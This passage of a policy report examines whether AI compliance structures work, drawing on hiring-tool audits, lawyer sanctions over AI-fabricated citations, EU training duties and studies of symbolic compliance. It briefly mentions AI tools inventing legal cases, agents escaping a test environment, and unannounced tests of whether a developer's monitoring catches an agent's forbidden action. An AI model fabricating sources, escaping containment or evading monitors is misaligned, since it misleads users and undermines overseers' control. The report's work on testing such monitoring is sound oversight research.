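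If the department spots one violation in 17 and then charges the theoretical maximum, an employer under review would expect to pay about $32,000 a year. If the department reviews only one employer in 100, the expected fine for a typical employer is about $320 a year, which is probably less than an independent audit costs. The employers that comply would then mainly be those that want to anyway.

Even less of the pressure reaches the companies that make the tools. Local Law 144 imposes no duties on them, and according to Sharma and Molamohammadi they can refuse to take part in audits by citing trade secrets. Lawsuits may put more direct pressure on them. In 2024, the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge allowed other older applicants to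 be invited to join the age-discrimination claim. A developer facing such a claim has a reason to test its product even if its customers don't ask it to.

Enforcement in New York may improve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and data analysis division. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. An employer without a list can hardly know whether it needs an audit, though law firms do earn money from such warnings.

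### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have been much better at catching lawyers who rely on false AI output, because the judge and the opposing side can look up every case a lawyer cites. In the best-known early example, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 a judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 in total. The firm arranged compulsory training on AI and technology.

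By the spring of 2026, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,000 decisions, from many countries, about citations and other material fabricated by AI. A large share concern people who represented themselves, and some ended without a penalty, so the figure is not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

The American firm Morgan & Morgan changed its rules after its lawyers cited non-existent cases from its in-house AI tool in a suit against Walmart. It warned its lawyers, who number more than 1,000, that they could be fired for false citations, and required them to acknowledge the risk of invented material before using the tool. The judge fined three lawyers a total of $5,000 in February 2025. Later that year, another large firm, Gordon Rees, agreed to pay more than $55,000 over a filing with false citations. It said it had updated its AI policy and introduced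 a rule on checking citations.

These responses cost little compared with hiring staff, but they are the kind of internal controls that De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts when the user is liable. A warning box may not change what lawyers do, however.

Some judges have decided that small fines are not enough. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three Butler Snow lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. The judge reasoned that there would be fewer cases if fines and embarrassment worked. Cases could have increased even if fines deterred some lawyers, because lawyers were using AI more and courts had started to look for false citations. Still, being removed from a case or losing the right to practise is a larger threat to a lawyer than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

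The judge did not punish Butler Snow itself, because it had taken reasonable precautions and responded properly when they failed. This works like a safe harbour for the firm, while the individual lawyer still has a strong reason to check AI output.

The developers of the AI tools paid nothing in these cases. Customers may still put some pressure on them, because false citations are unusually easy to notice. A law firm can test several products on questions it knows the answers to and buy the one that produces the fewest false citations. Comparing how well the products reason about a contract would be much harder.

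### Europe's duty to train staff

From 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act required developers and deployers to take measures to give staff who work with AI systems a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The level required depended on what the employees already knew, what they used the system for and whom it affected. The law did not set a number of training hours or require an exam. The European Commission said in its guidance that firms needed neither certificates nor a special AI officer, but that telling staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. A bank could plausibly have complied by giving its loan officers a short course and recording who attended.

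For the first 18 months no regulator could enforce the duty, because national supervision was not due to begin until August 2026. The Act's list of fines also omitted the duty, leaving penalties to national law. The main risk for a firm that ignored the duty was that someone harmed by its AI system would cite the lack of training in court.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from firms and having the Commission and national governments encourage them to train their staff instead. A firm planning its 2026 budget therefore had to consider that the duty might be gone before anyone could enforce it, which was a reason to book a course rather than hire a trainer.

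The amendment that grew out of this proposal, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed a stronger duty from August 2026 to December 2027. Under that duty, deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee them. The delay probably matters more for safety capacity than any change to the literacy duty, because a person with the authority to overrule a system directly controls its risks, and a literacy course only prepares someone for that role.

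### How many deployers have governance staff

Survey estimates of how many deployers have built AI safety capacity differ, largely because the surveys used different questions and sampled different groups. In 2025 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 77% of organisations in its survey were working on AI governance. Many of the more than 670 respondents worked in privacy or governance, so companies without such staff were less likely to be included.

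The consulting firm McKinsey found far less hiring. It surveyed 1,491 people at all levels of business in mid-2024 and published the results in March 2025. Among those whose organisations used AI, 13% said their organisation had hired AI compliance specialists in the past year, and 6% said it had hired AI ethics specialists. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before using it.

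The share of organisations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year, according to a more recent business survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But a policy costs much less than an employee, and respondents may be describing what their company intends rather than what it does.

The IAPP's 77% and McKinsey's 13% can both be roughly right. A firm that adds AI to its privacy officer's duties counts as working on governance in the IAPP's survey but not as making a new hire in McKinsey's. For a small deployer with two or three purchased tools, this may be sensible. At a large bank with hundreds of models, the officer would have little time to check any of them.

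## Working capacity and compliance on paper

A firm that wants to avoid a sanction can hire a safety chief, run a course and write a procedure. It can also hire publicists, or buy a certificate in place of real precautions. If courts and regulators check only that a procedure exists, the firm has little reason to make it work.

### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Some employers responded with visible structures such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. Others copied them, and personnel managers came to regard these structures as the normal way to obey the law. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls part of this process the "managerialization" of law. For example, a manager might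 treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash and settle it without asking whether anyone's rights were at stake.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more willing over time to treat an organisation's policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Organisations had therefore helped, through their own policies, to decide what the law required of them.

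This deference seems to help employers win. Krieger, Best and Edelman, in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found employers did better in cases where the judge relied on such structures without asking whether they worked. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, because a firm with a good grievance procedure may also discriminate less. And courts sometimes hold an employer liable despite its procedures, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* points out.

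The theory probably applies to AI, because California's SB 53 also leaves developers to decide much of what compliance involves. A judge who can't assess a set of safety tests may be tempted to ask only whether the developer has a safety framework. But the judge in the tugboat case did not accept common industry practice as sufficient, and a court could do the same for AI.

### Security technology in hospitals

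In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues tried to separate symbolic from substantive security controls in more than 5,000 American hospitals. They identified 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They measured investment by counting the security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. The average hospital used about one in 2005 and between four and five in 2012.

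Angst and colleagues had no record of how well staff used the technology, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the years. They called the group whose risk climbed steeply "symbolic adopters" and the one whose risk levelled off after 2006 "substantive adopters". Small, old, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching hospitals were less likely.

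In the model, a symbolic adopter's chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher than a substantive adopter's by 2013. But only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the estimate is right, at most about one hospital in 18 could have been a symbolic adopter.

The finding is also partly circular because the model identified symbolic adopters by their rising breaches, so their high breach rate can't confirm that their controls existed only on paper. More directly, hospitals with more security technology did not have fewer breaches. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach, and the association grew slightly stronger over time. Hospitals with more data to protect may buy more technology and also attract more thieves. Hospitals with intrusion detectors may also discover breaches that others miss.

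The pattern also appears outside hospitals. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, an eight-year study of 260 listed American companies, suggests that security spending may not prevent breaches unless the firm also becomes more aware of threats and how to counter them.

The timing of the spending may matter too. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009 and separated spending made before a breach from spending made in response to one. In one version of the analysis, which measured security controls by their monetary value, each unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower rate of breaches, and reactive spending with practically no difference.

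Legal pressure reduced the benefit of proactive spending from 4% per unit to about 1%. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments are more effective than forced ones. One explanation is that a mandate leads hospitals to work from a list of required purchases instead of from the threats they face.

The mandates can still lower the total number of breaches, even if each extra dollar spent under them achieves less. In the same model, among organisations with none of the measured spending, those covered by a law had a breach rate about 79% lower, though such a large gap probably also reflects other differences between organisations.

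### Training that employees click past

Training is easier to test than most controls. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. An employee who clicks usually sees a page of advice. Researchers can test whether the page helps by withholding it from some employees.

In the most thorough trial, published in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten different simulated phishing emails to 19,789 staff of a San Diego hospital system over eight months, without announcing when. Four groups received different kinds of training if they clicked, while a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average.

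How often staff fell for the fake emails depended far more on the email than on the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request about an Outlook password, but 31% fell for a message about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

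More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial in which training did harm. The trial followed more than 14,700 employees of a large company for 15 months. The half who received optional training after a mistake clicked on phishing emails 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. They may have done so because the training reassured them. In a questionnaire, 43% of the employees who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe.

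The same trial tested an internal control, a short warning above suspicious emails, which cut clicks by almost two-thirds. The effect would probably be smaller in daily use, because the warnings appeared only on the simulated emails and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Still, a warning appears when an employee is deciding whether to click, and by then they may have forgotten last month's advice.

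*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by Lain's group, did find that training slightly reduced mistakes. But according to Ho and colleagues, training did no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. The benefit may therefore come from the reminder rather than the training's content.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of the gap reflected lasting differences between people, but a click followed by training still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked got the training, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the mistake. The increase was largely absent when pages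 encouraged employees to report suspicious emails.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the most favourable result. Susceptibility fell by about half within six to eight months among some 1,300 employees. But the study compared later results with emails sent in January, before the training, and had no untrained group. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the fall came from training and how much from less tempting emails later in the year.

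These trials give little reason to expect much from a short AI course for a deployer's staff. A loan officer might benefit more than an office worker hurrying through email, because reviewing applications is the officer's main job. But a screen that requires the officer to check particular facts before refusing a loan would probably do more than an annual course or a page of tips.

### The rank and pay of risk chiefs

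Banks provide the best evidence on whether appointing a senior person reduces risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that added a risk committee and a chief risk officer because of the law with banks that already had both. They also compared banks just above and just below each size threshold. They found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, measured by swings in the bank's share price, and found weak evidence that the officer increased it. The sample included only 94 banks, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

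Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted any executive with the word "risk" in the job title as a risk officer. The law required the risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from company filings whether this happened, so the study was a better test of job titles than of authority.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure the authority of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank groups. Their index included whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its members had worked in banking. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, its losses on the stock market's worst days fell by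 0.62 standard deviations the following year.

The study compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain the result. But a bank that became more cautious could have both promoted its risk officer and reduced its risks because of that change.

There is less evidence on reporting lines. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also cite research that found banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, perhaps because the appointment made other managers feel freer to take risks.

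The evidence favours giving a safety chief real power rather than just creating the post. At an AI developer, a safety chief with real power could delay a launch that the head of product wanted, and that decision would be hard to overturn. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks that protection because the company's leaders can override it.

### When an auditor has to check the controls

Lawmakers can also require outsiders to examine a firm's controls. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and have an auditor examine them. American firms could delay both steps if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Foreign firms with a float below $700 million could delay only the auditor's examination.

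Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used these thresholds to separate the rule's effects from other changes at the time. Firms that had to comply reported more conservative profits, so the controls seem to have changed the accounts as well as the paperwork. But compliance was costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small firms.

Congress later made the small firms' exemption from the auditor's examination permanent, as *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* explains. Other research suggests that some firms deliberately stayed below the exemption threshold by investing less and paying out more cash.

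A size threshold makes sense for AI audits too, because part of the cost is the same for small and large firms. But a fall in share value would be weaker evidence against an AI audit rule, because accurate accounts mainly benefit investors, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who own no shares in the developer. AI auditors also have a harder job than financial auditors, who can trace a payment through the books. A developer has no equivalent record from which an auditor could calculate how dangerous a model is.

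### Making firms write and follow their own plans

Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. American rules on medical and financial data take this approach, as does SB 53. The approach's main weakness is that a firm can write an easy plan.

Rules that require firms to write plans can work for a while. Bennear (2007) found that factories in American states requiring pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic chemical releases by about 30% relative to factories elsewhere, but the effect faded after about six years. The factories may have found the cheapest improvements while writing their first plans. A frontier developer releases new models so often that it might keep finding new problems each time it updates its plan, provided it does more than copy the previous version.

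*Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* (Thaw, 2015) argues that disclosure rules should belong to a broader system of security regulation. On its own, a breach notification law leads firms to spend on avoiding reportable breaches, which is why hospitals encrypted their data but did little about careless staff. Requiring firms to plan their security makes them consider other risks too, and breach notices can then show regulators which plans are failing.

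Thaw also considers laws that require notice only when a breach creates a risk of harm, and recommends a presumption in favour of notifying. A firm that wanted to stay silent would have to show that the risk was low, which is difficult without good logs and people who can interpret them. Firms would therefore have less to gain from not investigating a breach.

SB 53 requires a plan and incident reports but has no such presumption. If it had one, a developer whose agents escaped from a test environment would have to report the escape unless it could show that the danger was small. The drawback would be more reports of trivial incidents, as with broad breach laws.

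### How formal structures gain force

A policy that a firm adopts for show can still change what it does later. Employees may invoke it, and whoever runs it may ask for money and authority. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found evidence of this in Edelman's field, using records from 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress saw the broadest gains, and training also worked better in those workplaces.

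Some controls take time to show results, so short studies can miss their benefits. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that formally attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first, perhaps because people were learning new systems, and fell only after the first year. Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term but did not keep falling. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders.

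The effect of a requirement also depends on the capacity a firm already has. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations, but not at those with mature ones. Even a fairly crude requirement might therefore help a deployer that has no register of its AI systems, while a frontier developer with an established safety team would gain less from it.

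Sceptics are right that the existence of a compliance structure proves little, but some structures did come to affect how firms worked. These usually had a person responsible for results, or enough time for staff to learn how to use them.

### Checks on a developer's safety capacity

The best evidence of working capacity is a decision that cost the firm something, or a problem that the firm caught without help.

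| Check | How a firm could make itself look good | Public information, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that a safety review delayed or changed, and reviews that leaders overrode | Present an engineering delay as caution | Single cases, such as an open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025 for more safety tests |
| Share of incidents the firm found before outsiders did, and how long it took | Count trivial finds, or monitor less | Some for Anthropic, including an incident that it missed from January to August 2026 |
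| Results of unannounced tests | Warn staff, or set easy tests | Z.ai's report of a live emergency drill, but no regular figures from developers |
| Serious flaws fixed by a deadline | Call the flaw minor, or move the deadline | Occasional examples in risk reports |
| Rank, pay and veto power of the safety chief | Give an impressive title with little authority | OpenAI's override power; pay of Anthropic's top executives, now that its shares trade publicly |

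The number of delayed releases is hard to interpret on its own, because a developer that fixes problems early may never have to delay a launch, while a careless one may delay several. Outsiders could tell more easily whether the review had any power if developers also published how often leaders overrode the reviewers.

The share of incidents found internally can mislead in a similar way. If a developer finds eight incidents and outsiders find two more, its share is 80%. If it then cuts its monitoring and finds none, while outsiders still find two, the share drops to zero, which reveals the change. But if most incidents harm nobody outside the company, outsiders may find none either, and the developer can report a year without incidents. As with incident reports to the state, outsiders would also need to know how much of its agents' activity the developer monitors.

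Unannounced tests avoid much of this problem because the tester knows how many events there were to detect. For instance, an evaluator could have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action, such as opening a dummy file outside its permissions. The evaluator would record whether the developer's monitoring detected the attempt, who responded and how long it took to stop the agent.

A handful of tests would not be enough. A developer that caught all of 10 test incidents could still be missing about a quarter of such incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to catch 59 in a row to show that it missed fewer than 5%. The tests also have to be about equally difficult each year. At the San Diego hospitals, switching from the holiday email to the password email would have cut the failure rate from 31% to 2% even if no one had learned anything.

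METR's staff inside Anthropic may be best placed to run such tests. Anthropic could publish how many incidents it caught and how quickly, while keeping the details of each test private so that nobody learned how to evade its monitoring.
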